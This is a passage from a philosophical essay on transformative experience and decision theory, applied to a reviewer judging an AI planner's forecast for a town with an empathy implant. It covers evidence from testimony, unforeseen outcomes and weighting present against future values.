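The verdict reverses once the probability of the worst outcome passes 0.26, which is 16 percentage points above the planner's estimate of 10%. That margin may be too small. If the estimate came from 20 people who had lived with something similar, two of whom did badly, chance alone could easily produce that result when the true share was anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

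The rating of the worst outcome affects the total much less than its probability does. If those residents rated their lives at 0 instead of 5, the total would fall only to 61.5. This is partly because the scale stops at 0, whereas Paul's warning that an unknown subjective value might outweigh everything else assumes a scale with no floor. On such a scale, the worst life would have to score −115 to cancel the plan's advantage. Someone who felt her neighbours' grief day and night might say that 0 was not low enough, so the reviewer should find out whether the people who gave the ratings had any way to say so.

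Even with no evidence, the reviewer needs probabilities. Under a traditional rule, the principle of indifference, she should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. With a probability of one third on each rating, the plan is worth about 43, and she should reject it. Suppose she then notices that a resident could reach 80 in two ways, by taking to the new life at once or by growing into it. She now has four possibilities, two of them worth 80, so the plan is worth 52.5 and her verdict reverses, although she has learned nothing about the town.

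Pettigrew recognises this weakness but replies that it affects any guess made without evidence. If he has a handkerchief in his pocket that is either red or blue, the probability of red likewise depends on whether one counts light blue and dark blue separately. This is a fair reply to Paul, because it shows that new experiences create no special difficulty for decision theory. But it does little to help the reviewer, who still has to make a judgement about the town with the problem unsolved. Much of Dougherty and colleagues' argument has the same limitation. They expect big life decisions to remain very hard, perhaps sometimes impossible to make rationally, and argue only that the newness of the experience is not the cause.

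Paul replied in the comments under Pettigrew's post by offering him two options. If a person deciding whether to have a child only needs to know the number that measures each outcome's value, she faces enormous uncertainty because she cannot use imagination to narrow the possibilities, and having a child becomes something like rolling a many-sided die. If she must also grasp what the number stands for in lived experience, which she cannot do, she needs some other basis for the decision, such as wanting more help on the farm. Pettigrew accepted the first option. He said decision theory is useful because it can compare very different outcomes by their value alone, and that evidence can reduce the uncertainty just as it does for a medical treatment. Paul agreed that the method works formally but objected that it is an unacceptable way to make a decision that shapes one's whole life.

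That complaint may trouble a reviewer less than it would a prospective parent, because a reviewer expects to work from figures. For her, the method is only as reliable as the evidence it uses.

### What other people's reports are worth

Paul doubts parents' testimony partly because people have social reasons to say they love being parents. Pettigrew points out that Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can allow for this pressure. The reviewer estimates how often someone who is unhappy would claim to be happy and adjusts the reported share. Suppose 80% of people who made some change are glad of it and say so, while half of the 20% who regret it also say they are glad. Then 90% report being glad, but one in nine of those reports is false.

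Evidence on parenthood depends heavily on what people are asked. In a 2016 German survey of 1,228 parents, about 20% said they regretted having had children, and the children's ages made little difference. Using a long-running German household panel, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found in 2011 that only 7.2% of parents had a lasting fall in life satisfaction after a birth, while 88.4% showed no long-term effect. Both the 20% and the 7.2% could be accurate, since a mother can be as satisfied with her life as before and still think she would have done better to stay childless.

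Bloom (2019), a psychologist, presents further findings in *Arguing with the Vampire* as a conversation with a friend who wants to turn him into a vampire. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked about 900 employed women to recall each day's activities, and the women rated time with their children as less enjoyable than watching television, shopping or preparing food. When researchers ask instead how meaningful life is, parents report more meaning than people without children. In a comparison of 22 countries, parents in Norway and Hungary were happier than childless couples, while parents in Britain and Australia were less happy. Parents in the United States fell furthest below childless couples. Policies such as paid leave accounted for part of the difference. For the town, this suggests that reports from people who adopted one feature of the plan elsewhere may depend heavily on arrangements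 that the reports never mention.

Selection distorts the figures too. People who choose a change are often the ones it suits, so their contentment is weak evidence of how it would suit everyone else. Bloom describes an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt that partly avoids this problem. Levitt set up a website where people who were undecided about something important, such as leaving a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin, with heads meaning they should make the change. He recorded more than 20,000 tosses over a year and emailed people two and six months later. Those who had made a big change reported being happier, though that alone might only show that the change suited the people who chose it. But the toss was random, and people who got heads were both more likely to make the change and happier later than people who got tails.

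A town could copy the design by drawing lots among volunteers for a trial of the implant. The result would cover only a few months, and only undecided people who answered the follow-up questions. Residents who were sure they did not want an implant would not have volunteered, but the full plan includes them.

Even a perfect average may not fit the person who consults it. She may belong to an exceptional group, and the difficulty of deciding which group's figures apply to her is known as the reference class problem. Suppose 2,000 of the town's 10,000 residents already find other people's moods exhausting, and that most of those who would fare badly with the implant come from among them. The planner's totals could then break down like this:

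| Residents | Rating of 80 | Rating of 45 | Rating of 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 easily exhausted | 600 | 600 | 800 | 39.5 |
| 8,000 others | 5,400 | 2,400 | 200 | 67.6 |
| All 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 62 |

The bottom row is the original forecast, and it describes neither group. For someone in the first row, the plan is worse than her present life, even though the planner made no error. She might also have grown up in a commune. People raised in communes usually do well in shared households, but there may be no data on those who are also easily exhausted. Pettigrew compares her to a doctor who knows how often a drug works in several groups of patients and must decide which group her patient most resembles. He suspects that sometimes there may be no correct answer. He also considers this a general problem, and again he is probably right, but a doctor can watch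 what the drug does and change the prescription.

Some evidence is too thin or too jumbled to yield one probability. Dougherty and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the question is how likely it is that toothpaste comes next. Some philosophers, though not Elga, think the sensible response is a range of probabilities. Suppose the reviewer's probability for the worst outcome ranges from 0.05 to 0.30, with any change offset by the probability of the best outcome. The plan's expected value then ranges from about 66 down to 47. The present life has a value of 50, which falls inside that range, so the method does not determine what she should do.

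### When the planner is the only witness

Customers of the Mystery Closet had all been inside the same closet, but nobody has lived in the proposed town, so the reviewer must rely on the planner's forecast instead of testimony. The planner infers that forecast from other lives, perhaps those of people in communal households, people with cochlear implants, and nurses who spend their days among distressed strangers. The planner has judged that these lives resemble the new one and decided how far to adjust for the differences. A person who has her own reports, observations and resemblances can check them against each other, but if the planner picked all three, their agreement is weak evidence for the forecast.

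Pettigrew's formula will still return a number, but the probabilities in it measure the planner's confidence, and the reviewer needs her own. Bayes' theorem shows how far a favourable forecast should move her. Suppose she begins by thinking it as likely as not that the plan would leave residents better off. Suppose also that the planner issues favourable forecasts for 95% of the plans that would succeed and for 60% of those that would fail. After reading a favourable forecast, she should put the chance of success at

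(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

which is a modest gain. Now suppose the planner submits only plans that it expects to go well. Every plan on her desk then has a favourable forecast, the good and the bad alike, and reading it tells her nothing that she could not have inferred from the plan's arrival.

The size of the forecast also needs correcting, because a planner that compares a thousand designs and submits the highest-scoring one will tend to choose a design whose score was too high, even if the planner's errors fall evenly in both directions. The town's forecast of 62 is probably somewhat too high for this reason, and it has only 12 points to spare.

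The reviewer can get closer to testimony by asking for the reports behind each percentage, including how many people gave them, who chose those people, and what they were asked. She can have somebody other than the planner pick the reference class and see whether the chance of the worst outcome stays below 0.26. The planner's past forecasts are also useful if anyone compared them with what people later said. A good record on shorter working weeks would be a reason to believe its next forecast about working hours, but a much weaker reason to believe a forecast about the implant, because the earlier cases could not have exposed a mistake about a sense that nobody had.

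### How much weight people give to what a life is like

There might be an easier way out. If what a life is like counts for only a small part of its value, the reviewer can leave the unknown part unknown and decide on the rest. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, defend a version of this idea. Their example is a woman choosing whether to have a child, who gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what being a mother would be like. Her partner is keen, which scores 1 for having a child and 0 against. Money is neutral and scores 0.5 each way. Leaving out what it would be like, the totals are

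Child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

No child: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Staying childless would reach only 0.425 even if motherhood turned out to be miserable and the whole 0.25 went to that option, so she can rank her options without the missing value. Reuter and Messerli prove that an unknown consideration can always overturn the result if it carries at least half the weight, and they take this to be what Paul means when she calls subjective value "central" to such choices. If it carries less than half, whether it can overturn the result depends on the other considerations.

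They then asked people recruited online how they would decide. In the parenthood case 53 people without children rated six considerations from 0 to 10. Another 39 considered becoming a vampire, and 41 considered whether to stay on an Earth ruled by aliens or be sent to an unknown planet. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, later put the parenthood question to 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The average ratings were close, and they came in the same order:

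| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What it will feel like to be a parent | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to become a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

What the life would feel like ranked second in the vampire case, behind openness to change. It ranked first under alien rule, though not reliably ahead of the other considerations. When Reuter and Messerli converted the parenthood ratings into shares of the total weight, it received 17%. They had not asked whether each consideration favoured or opposed having a child, so they worked through all 32 combinations for the other five. On average, the unknown value could have changed the outcome in only 35% of these combinations. They conclude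 that most people have a good chance of choosing rationally.

The 17% is less trustworthy than it seems, because it depends heavily on how many considerations the questionnaire listed. Six considerations rated equally would get 16.7% each, and for any one to reach half, a participant would have to give it as many points as the other five together. If the list had contained only the partner, the costs and the feeling of being a parent, the same rating of 7.68 would have amounted to 31%. The model also limits every consideration to between 0 and 1, which rules out the kind of overwhelming value that Paul has in mind.

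A scoring sheet could lead a reviewer to give too little weight to what life would be like in a proposed future. If a planner lists thirty measurable benefits and adds one line for that, a reviewer who weights every line equally gives it about 3% of the total.

Chituc and colleagues object to the interpretation on different grounds. Psychologists have found that people give more weight to things they can easily assess, a tendency known as evaluability bias. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds will choose by size and ignore clarity, which he may care about but cannot judge. Participants may have given little weight to what parenthood is like for the same reason. If so, they should want to find out what it is like, and the researchers tested this by offering them an imaginary machine. It would transport them to a possible future for 24 hours as the parent of their own child and return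 them with vivid memories and no time lost.

Of the 100 participants, 76% said they would use the machine, and 91% of those would pay to do so. The median offer was $150, but a few very large offers, up to $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who wanted children but were unsure, 96% would use the machine, compared with 47% of those who were certain they did not want any. Many said they wanted to see what being a parent was like, or that it would help them decide.

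That is fair evidence that people care about the missing information. It is weaker evidence that evaluability bias lowered the ratings, because no one tested whether making parenthood easier to assess would increase its weight. The researchers propose that experiment. They also recognise that some participants may have wanted to experience a day in the future for its novelty, though that would not explain why undecided participants were more interested. The $150 was hypothetical, because the machine does not exist and no one had to pay.

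For the town, the bias would favour the features a reviewer can score. She can compare hours worked and money saved by sharing a kitchen, and may decide on those alone and overlook the implant, which she cannot score. One precaution is to fix the weight of each feature before anyone sees the forecasts, so that she can judge how much it matters without being influenced by how easy it is to measure.

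### Whether the choice is still one's own

Many people who wanted the machine wanted to find out for themselves, and Paul thinks this wish deserves respect. She argues that someone who relies on other people's reports may choose well, but the choice would not be authentically their own. She makes this objection to Sally's decision to give up having a child because of statistics.

Paul's critics mostly deny that Sally has given anything up. Bykvist thinks the example conflates two versions of her. One wants a child because she believes it will make her happy, and changes her mind when she learns that it probably won't. She is using evidence to get what she wants. The other had no view of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. Handing control of her future to someone else would be bizarre, but it goes far beyond consulting the evidence. Dougherty and colleagues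 similarly argue that a decision can be first-personal because the person imagines herself in each future, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. They tie authenticity to the second, which is possible even if she relies entirely on what others tell her.

In an earlier exchange that Bloom quotes, Paul also replies that the figures describe how having a child and being happy have gone together for other people, which is not evidence about how it would go for Sally. Bloom's vampire finds this absurd. Everything Sally knows about antibiotics also comes from their effects on other people, and she would be mad to refuse them for that reason. Bloom tries to defend Paul by distinguishing facts about circumstances, such as tomorrow's rain, from facts about one's own reactions. The vampire answers that other people's accounts of their reactions led her to try LSD and avoid heroin, and that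 she felt no loss of autonomy either time. She then tells him about a man who always orders steak, always regrets it, and one evening takes his wife's advice and has the salmon.

Paul's position is less extreme than these examples make it seem. In the same exchange she says that a would-be parent should weigh what others tell her and the best scientific evidence. She also wants the parent's own sense of what parenthood will be like to be central to the decision, since the parent will spend eighteen years raising the child. She and Bloom still disagree about how much that sense is worth as evidence. Bloom thinks it is worth little, because people are poor at predicting their own happiness, and for transformative experiences he would rely on others' reports more than usual. He seems to have the better case about evidence. Paul could still say that a person may want to understand the life she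 is choosing as well as choose correctly, and that no set of figures can give her that understanding.

The town can take a practical test from Bykvist's two Sallys. Before a reviewer sees the planner's forecast, she can write down what she wants for the residents and which result would make her say no, such as a more than one in four chance of ending up at 5. If the forecast then persuades her, she has used it as evidence, but if no figure would have led her to refuse, the planner has made the decision.

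## Allowing for outcomes that no one can describe yet

A reviewer who lists in advance the results that would make her refuse can include only those she has thought of. The planner's forecast has the same limit. It gives three ways life in the town could turn out, rated 80, 45 and 5, and their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no probability for any other outcome.

She can be ignorant of the new life in two ways. She may not know how good or bad a listed outcome would be, such as some residents feeling their neighbours' grief at night. An outcome may also be missing from the list. Perhaps nobody, including the planner, has considered that children who grow up with the implant might never learn to ask other people how they feel. Reports from nurses who work among distressed strangers can help her judge the grief, but she cannot seek evidence about an effect on children that nobody has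 thought of.

### Transformative choice as awareness growth

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson think Paul's cases are distinctive because the person choosing cannot list all the possible outcomes. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), they accept Paul's account of what a prospective parent cannot know and ask what kind of ignorance this is. Uncertainty about which of the listed outcomes will happen is too ordinary to explain Paul's examples. Being unable to put exact probabilities on those outcomes, as with the toothpaste and the jellyfish, is less ordinary, but they doubt that it is strange enough. That leaves the parent's inability to say what the possible outcomes are. On this view, a person faces a transformative choice when she expects awareness growth if she takes the new option.

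A person's awareness of possible outcomes can grow in two ways. In expansion, she recognises an outcome that was not covered by anything on her list. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness she had never heard of, in which she still functions reasonably well. In refinement, she notices a feature that splits the outcomes she already knew about into more specific ones. She might realise that how much she enjoys company as a parent depends on how sociable her child is.

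This is an argument by elimination, and Steele and Stefánsson admit that any novel course of action can bring awareness growth, not only one that brings new feelings. In their 2021 book, *Beyond Uncertainty*, they count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without more evidence or reflection. By this definition, the early industrialists who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect were unaware of that possibility, and someone who forgot to think about her health when choosing a career was unaware of the possible effects on it.

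Pettigrew's formula formally covers outcomes that nobody has described, because it lists every value an option could have and such outcomes must still have some value. But a reviewer arrives at her probabilities by thinking of ways the new life could go, and a way she has not thought of adds nothing to any of them. So she needs some method of correcting for what she left out.

### A catch-all outcome

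The simplest repair is to add one more column to the table and label it "??". Steele and Stefánsson call this a subjective catch-all, an entry for whatever she suspects she has missed. She gives it a probability and a value, like any other outcome.

Allowing for outcomes that no one can describe yet is similar to something people do in everyday decisions. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a collision or a swooping magpie. She leaves out those details because she thinks they make no difference to her choice, whereas someone reviewing an AI-proposed future leaves details out because she doesn't know them, and would include them if she could.

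A reviewer's choices may reveal what value she gives the catch-all. *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a policy-maker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She would rather go ahead in every scenario she can describe, yet she decides against it. Her decision is consistent if she thinks the undescribed outcomes are likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the rest. Similarly, a reviewer can believe all the planner's figures and still vote no, as long as she is willing to stand by what her vote implies about the outcomes nobody has listed.

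That test works only once she has made up her mind. To help her do so, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle they call Awareness Reflection. She should ask how somebody exactly like herself, except aware of more, would value the outcome, and adopt that value. If she isn't sure what that person would think, she averages over the possibilities:

v(outcome) = Σ P(v⁺ᵢ) × v⁺ᵢ(outcome)

where each v⁺ᵢ is one set of values she might have once she is aware of more, and P(v⁺ᵢ) is how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that her better-informed self would rate the town's unforeseen outcomes at 40 on average, a 30% chance of 20 and a 20% chance of 0. She should value the catch-all at 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 26.

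The principle applies only when greater awareness is the only thing that changes. Steele and Stefánsson do not think anyone should defer to a future self whose judgement has been distorted by a mind-altering drug, and they concede that the conditions may rarely hold. They don't hold straightforwardly in the town, where the implant would teach residents things and also change what they want. Steele and Stefánsson answer that a person should defer only to future selves she considers more enlightened, and that she surely has some confidence, however little, that there will be one. This keeps the formula usable, but she still has to decide which of her possible future selves to trust.

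The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2014) also give undiscovered consequences a probability and a value. As Steele and Stefánsson read them, this value measures how much the person likes being surprised, which is close to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of revelation. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as a last resort. That seems right in the town's case, since a reviewer who enjoys surprises on holiday learns nothing about implants from that.

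### Making room for the new entry

Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability she gives the catch-all has to come from the listed outcomes. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they named reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) is an early statement of the rule.

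Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule with a cinema that shows one foreign film each night. A moviegoer thinks the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it will be either a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises it could be a drama. She must now think a thriller or a comedy somewhat less likely than before, but she has no obvious reason to change her view about the language, so German should still be twice as likely as French.

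The planner's probabilities are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If the reviewer reserves 0.2 for unforeseen outcomes, the rule keeps that ratio and leaves 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 for the others. It does not determine whether 0.2 was the right amount to reserve. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out more generally that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add a further assumption to narrow the range.

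The rule can also fail, because a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) describes a man who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship. The ratio between two old possibilities has changed, yet it would be odd to call him irrational.

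Something similar could happen in the town without a new outcome being added to the list. Suppose a panel member asks whether the implants work during sleep. Nobody had thought about it, but the others now realise that they probably do, and that the residents who fare worst will be those whose nights are disturbed. The chance of the best outcome might drop from 0.6 to 0.45, and the chance of the worst might rise from 0.1 to 0.25. The ratio between them would fall from 6 : 1 to less than 2 : 1, and the plan's expected value would fall from 62 to 50.75, barely above that of the present life.

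Defenders of the rule can reply that two things happened in quick succession. The panel became aware of a new feature, which left the ratios the same, and then its members drew an ordinary inference from it. Steele and Stefánsson think this reply is artificial, since no separate event prompts the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) also proposes two stages, but in his account a person first revises her picture of what is possible and then extends her beliefs to cover it. Other economists have loosened the rule itself. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to make an old outcome impossible. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) lets a person who was not fully confident in her original probabilities drop them when she discovers what she had missed, and suggests that this may suit transformative experiences better.

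As a reasonable first step, a reviewer can follow the rule and shrink the listed probabilities in proportion, then ask whether the new possibility changes how likely the listed outcomes are relative to one another. Schipper's version is also a useful warning that if the planner turns out to have overlooked something large, its estimates of 60, 30 and 10% may no longer be worth adjusting.

### The town with a reserve

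The planner's base estimate of 62 beats the present life, at 50, by 12 points. If r is the reserve and x is the average value of the unforeseen outcomes, the plan is now worth

(1 − r) × 62 + r × x

The present life stays at 50, assuming the surprises come from the plan. Events that would happen either way, such as a drought, matter only if they would affect the new life differently from the old. The plan is worse than the present life when x is below 62 − 12/r.

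| Reserve for unforeseen outcomes | Value from the listed outcomes | Plan loses if the unforeseen average less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.8 | −58 |
| 0.2 | 49.6 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 43.4 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 37.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 38 |

With a reserve of 0.2, the verdict reverses only if the unforeseen outcomes average below 2, which is worse than the worst life the planner forecast. With a reserve of 0.4, it reverses if they average below 32. The reviewer who valued the catch-all at 26 would therefore approve the plan with the smaller reserve, where its expected value is 54.8, and reject it with the larger one, where it is 47.6. She knows the same things about shared households and implants in both cases. If she assumes instead that the unforeseen outcomes will be about as good as life is now, she would approve the plan with any reserve below 1.

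On a scale that stops at 0, a reserve below about 0.19 can never change the result. But an outcome that nobody has described might deserve a rating below 0. Suppose the reviewer reserves only 0.1, with 0.09 for fairly mild outcomes that average 40 and 0.01 for a disaster that she rates at −1,000. The plan is then worth 55.8 + 0.09 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 49.4, and she should reject it because of a 1% chance of something she can't describe.

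A rating of −1,000 sounds absurd, but it isn't especially extreme. It fits someone who would give up a certain 50 for a gamble on 80 as long as the chance of disaster was under about 3%. Someone who would refuse the same gamble at 1% must rate the disaster below −2,900. The scale stops at the top too, of course, and a 1% chance of a life at 1,000 would add as much as the disaster takes away. A reviewer can reverse the result in either direction with figures that no evidence supports or rules out. (A rule that looks only at the worst case avoids the averaging, but here nobody can say what the worst case is.)

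This makes the expected value of 62 look more reliable than it is. Even if the planner drew its three probabilities from thousands of reports, the verdict can still depend on a reserve that somebody made up. If the planner leaves out the catch-all, it implicitly sets the reserve at 0.

### Evidence for the size of the reserve

Steele and Stefánsson think that experience of similar decisions can guide a decision-maker, though their paper gives no figures. They take the idea from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who suggest a rule of thumb for environmental interventions, that unexpected things sometimes happen and "the unexpected is always bad". Steele and Stefánsson would use narrower groups of decisions and expect a more mixed record. When people change careers, for example, the surprises may be moderately good about as often as moderately bad.

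Their own historical examples are mixed. In the 1920s Australia released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked, but other imported pest controls ended badly. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when coal was the usual alternative. Its decision-makers could not have chosen hydropower for its climate benefits, which later turned out to count in its favour.

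For the town, she would want to know how often people who went through comparable changes report consequences that nobody had mentioned. They would have to write down their expectations beforehand, because people easily believe afterwards that they saw things coming. Suppose 200 people did this before moving into communal housing, and two years later 60 of them said that something on nobody's list had made a large difference to their lives. If those 60 now rate their lives at 30 on average, the reviewer could set the reserve at 0.3 and its value at 30, which makes the plan worth 52.4. Suppose instead that she used 200 people who gained or regained a sense, and 90 of them reported such a surprise, with the same average rating. The reserve would be 0.45 and the plan would be worth 47.6. The choice of reference class again decides the verdict, and the implant makes the second group hard to ignore,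 since regaining a sense can bring surprises like Bradford's distress at flaking paint.

The planner should avoid counting the same surprises twice. People who rate their lives after a change have already experienced whatever they failed to foresee, so their ratings reflect it. If her forecast relies on such ratings, the reserve needs to cover only surprises that might happen in the town but did not happen to those people. The reserve could be small for shared households, but it should be larger for the whole combination of changes, which nobody has lived with.

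A record of reports can also show roughly how complete a list of consequences is. For example, 400 people in communal households might each name the consequence that mattered most to them, with 20 consequences coming up only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, would then put the chance that the next person names something new at about 20 in 400, or 5%. If nearly every report repeats an earlier one, the list is probably close to complete for households like those. The estimate doesn't show how bad the missing consequences are.

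Some evidence suggests that the reserve need not be huge. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. If unlisted consequences regularly overturned people's expectations, transformative events would probably produce larger errors. But researchers can study only events that somebody has already been through. The town's residents would be the first to experience their proposed future, so they couldn't learn from others as prospective parents can.

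### What a planner with wider awareness can add

Awareness Reflection doesn't directly support letting a planner fill in the catch-all, even though the planner may foresee consequences that no reviewer would think of. Under Awareness Reflection, a reviewer should defer to someone who shares her values and beliefs and is aware of more, but a planner could be aware of far more without sharing her values or beliefs.

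If the planner reports only that there is a 10% chance of an outcome it cannot explain, and that residents would rate it at 15, she can put those figures into the sum. She is then like a visitor to the Mystery Closet who has one witness instead of thousands. If the planner instead reports that after some years residents may be unable to tell whether a bad mood is their own or a neighbour's, she can move that outcome from the catch-all to the list. She can also ask herself how much she would mind, look for people with similar experiences, and raise it with the rest of the panel.

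She needs to understand the consequence but not the mechanism. An industrialist of 1800 could not have followed the physics of the greenhouse effect, but he could have understood that burning coal would lead to hotter summers and higher seas. Some effects of a new sense may be impossible to explain in familiar terms like these, and those have to stay in the reserve however clearly the planner foresees them.

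The planner's additions do not always justify reserving less probability for unlisted outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson apply Awareness Reflection to probabilities as well as values, so if she expects that learning more would make the unlisted outcomes seem likelier, she should raise their probability now. Suppose she asks the planner for anything it left out, and it names three serious consequences. She can take those three out of the catch-all and value them. But if she expects a second request to produce three more, she should reserve more probability for what is still missing than she did before she asked.

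## Weighing the values held before and after the change

Even if the planner has overlooked nothing important and the reviewer trusts every figure in its forecast, she still has to decide whose ratings to use. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), Pettigrew defines the value of an act relative to particular probabilities and utilities, so one act can have several values at once, and the town's plan has at least three.

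| Standard | New life | Old life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 30 | 50 | Plan loses by 20 |
| Later values | 62 | 20 | Plan wins by 42 |
| Each life on its own terms, as the people living it would rate it | 62 | 50 | Plan wins by 12 |

The calculations so far have mostly compared 62 with 50, which judges each life on its own terms, but that choice needs a defence.

### What can be said for each standard

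The case for present values is the simplest. They are the only values residents have when they decide, and orthodox decision theory uses no others. They may also include convictions that a resident wants to protect from her later self. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) retells a well-known example of this from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, adding names for the characters. Pyotr, a young nineteenth-century Russian count, is a socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies, and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. By the time his father dies years later, Pyotr has become thoroughly bourgeois, and he asks Anna to cancel the document.

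Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in a sense that matters ethically, a different person from the young man who received the promise. A resident of the town might likewise ask her family now to have her implant removed within the first year, whatever she says by then.

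The explanation also supports the older Pyotr's side, however. If he is in some sense a different person, he can ask what right the young man had to give away his inheritance. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that weaker psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can make past commitments less binding. Judging by present values would also rule out many changes that people go on to welcome. For example, the man in Ullmann-Margalit's note, who feared that fatherhood would make him boring, would have stayed childless. And some people already want to have different values. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, cares about seriousness in everything and doesn't want to stop, but he would like to care about it slightly less and about frivolity slightly more. Similarly, a resident could rate the new life at 30 and wish she were someone who would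 enjoy it.

The case for later values is that residents will live with the result for decades. If a big decision changes the basis on which people reason, as Ullmann-Margalit thought, it is hard to see why the old values should be decisive when nobody will hold them by the time the effects arrive. People often reason this way about smaller things, as when someone makes herself run because she will be glad afterwards.

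Pettigrew thinks the reasoning is faulty even there, as his example shows. Deborah wants a child but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, and if she waits three months there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait, but if she waits, she will be just as glad of the other child. Since her future gladness cannot settle the matter, she should decide by her present preference for a healthy child.

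He also offers a case that involves only taste. A diner can take a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eat the sorbet. Or she can take a pill that makes her hate the sorbet, and hate the chocolate slightly less, and then eat the chocolate. Either way, she will prefer chocolate to lemon. The first option is still plainly better, because she will love what she eats. The comparison depends on how much she would like each dessert with the tastes she would have while eating it.

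For the town, this is a strong argument against using the 20. Settled residents would give the old life that rating, but nobody with their values would be living it. If the town rejects the plan, residents will keep living the old life with roughly their present values, and they rate it at 50.

The remaining option, comparing each life on its own terms, also has a serious fault. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society rates it at 2. She can campaign for modest reforms and live in a society she would rate at 3, or she can train herself to approve of things as they are and rate the unreformed society at 6. On its own terms, the second life is much better. Pettigrew, who gives this example with letters instead of numbers, calls such results monstrous when the person comes to value oppression. Milder cases only look like selling out, but they are still troubling. By this standard, a planner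 that improves the town can score no better than one that changes the residents so that they rate it more highly. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a related worry, raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a government nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Each standard ignores somebody who seems to have a claim. An alternative is to count everyone who does. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes the prudent person as someone who always acts to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Pettigrew later turned a similar idea into a decision rule.

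He treats a person as a kind of corporate body made up of past, present and future selves. The University of Bristol existed in 1925 and in 2018, but with different members, and a person, he suggests, is similar. The present self is like a chief executive, who decides for the whole body during her time in office. She can rely on her own beliefs about the facts, because the others share her aim of getting the facts right and she has done her best. Values are different. A member of a group could fairly complain if the person deciding for everyone used only her own tastes, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of what the different selves value:

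V(A) = Σ p(s) × [α₁U₁(A, s) + α₂U₂(A, s) + … + αₙUₙ(A, s)]

This is the ordinary expected-value sum, except that each s also determines how the person's values develop. U₁ to Uₙ are the values of her successive selves. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ from one s to another.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. At present she gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. Police work tends to make people value conformity more, so if she joins the police she will come to rate that life at 10 and conservation work at 1. If she chooses conservation, her values will not change. Leaving her past selves out and giving her present self a weight of α, police work is worth

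3α + 10(1 − α)

and conservation work is worth 5α + 5(1 − α), or simply 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

The town's sum has the same form. If w is the weight on present values, the new life scores 30w + 62(1 − w), and the present life scores 50 whatever w is, because residents who reject the plan keep their values. The new life wins if

62 − 32w > 50

so the reviewer should approve the plan only if w is below 0.375. Setting w at 1 reproduces the verdict of present values, and setting it at 0 compares each life on its own terms. No weight reproduces the comparison of 62 with 20. The 20 drops out of the sum just as Aneri's 1 does, since both are ratings of a life that the person giving them would not be living.

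Pettigrew's rule still uses the residents' rating of 30 for the new life, although they had little to base it on. If better information led them to rate that life at 45, the plan would win for any w below about 0.71. If it led them to say 10, the threshold would fall to 0.23. The reviewer therefore still faces the difficulties of estimating an unfamiliar life, although they have less effect on the result when w is small.

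### How to set the weights

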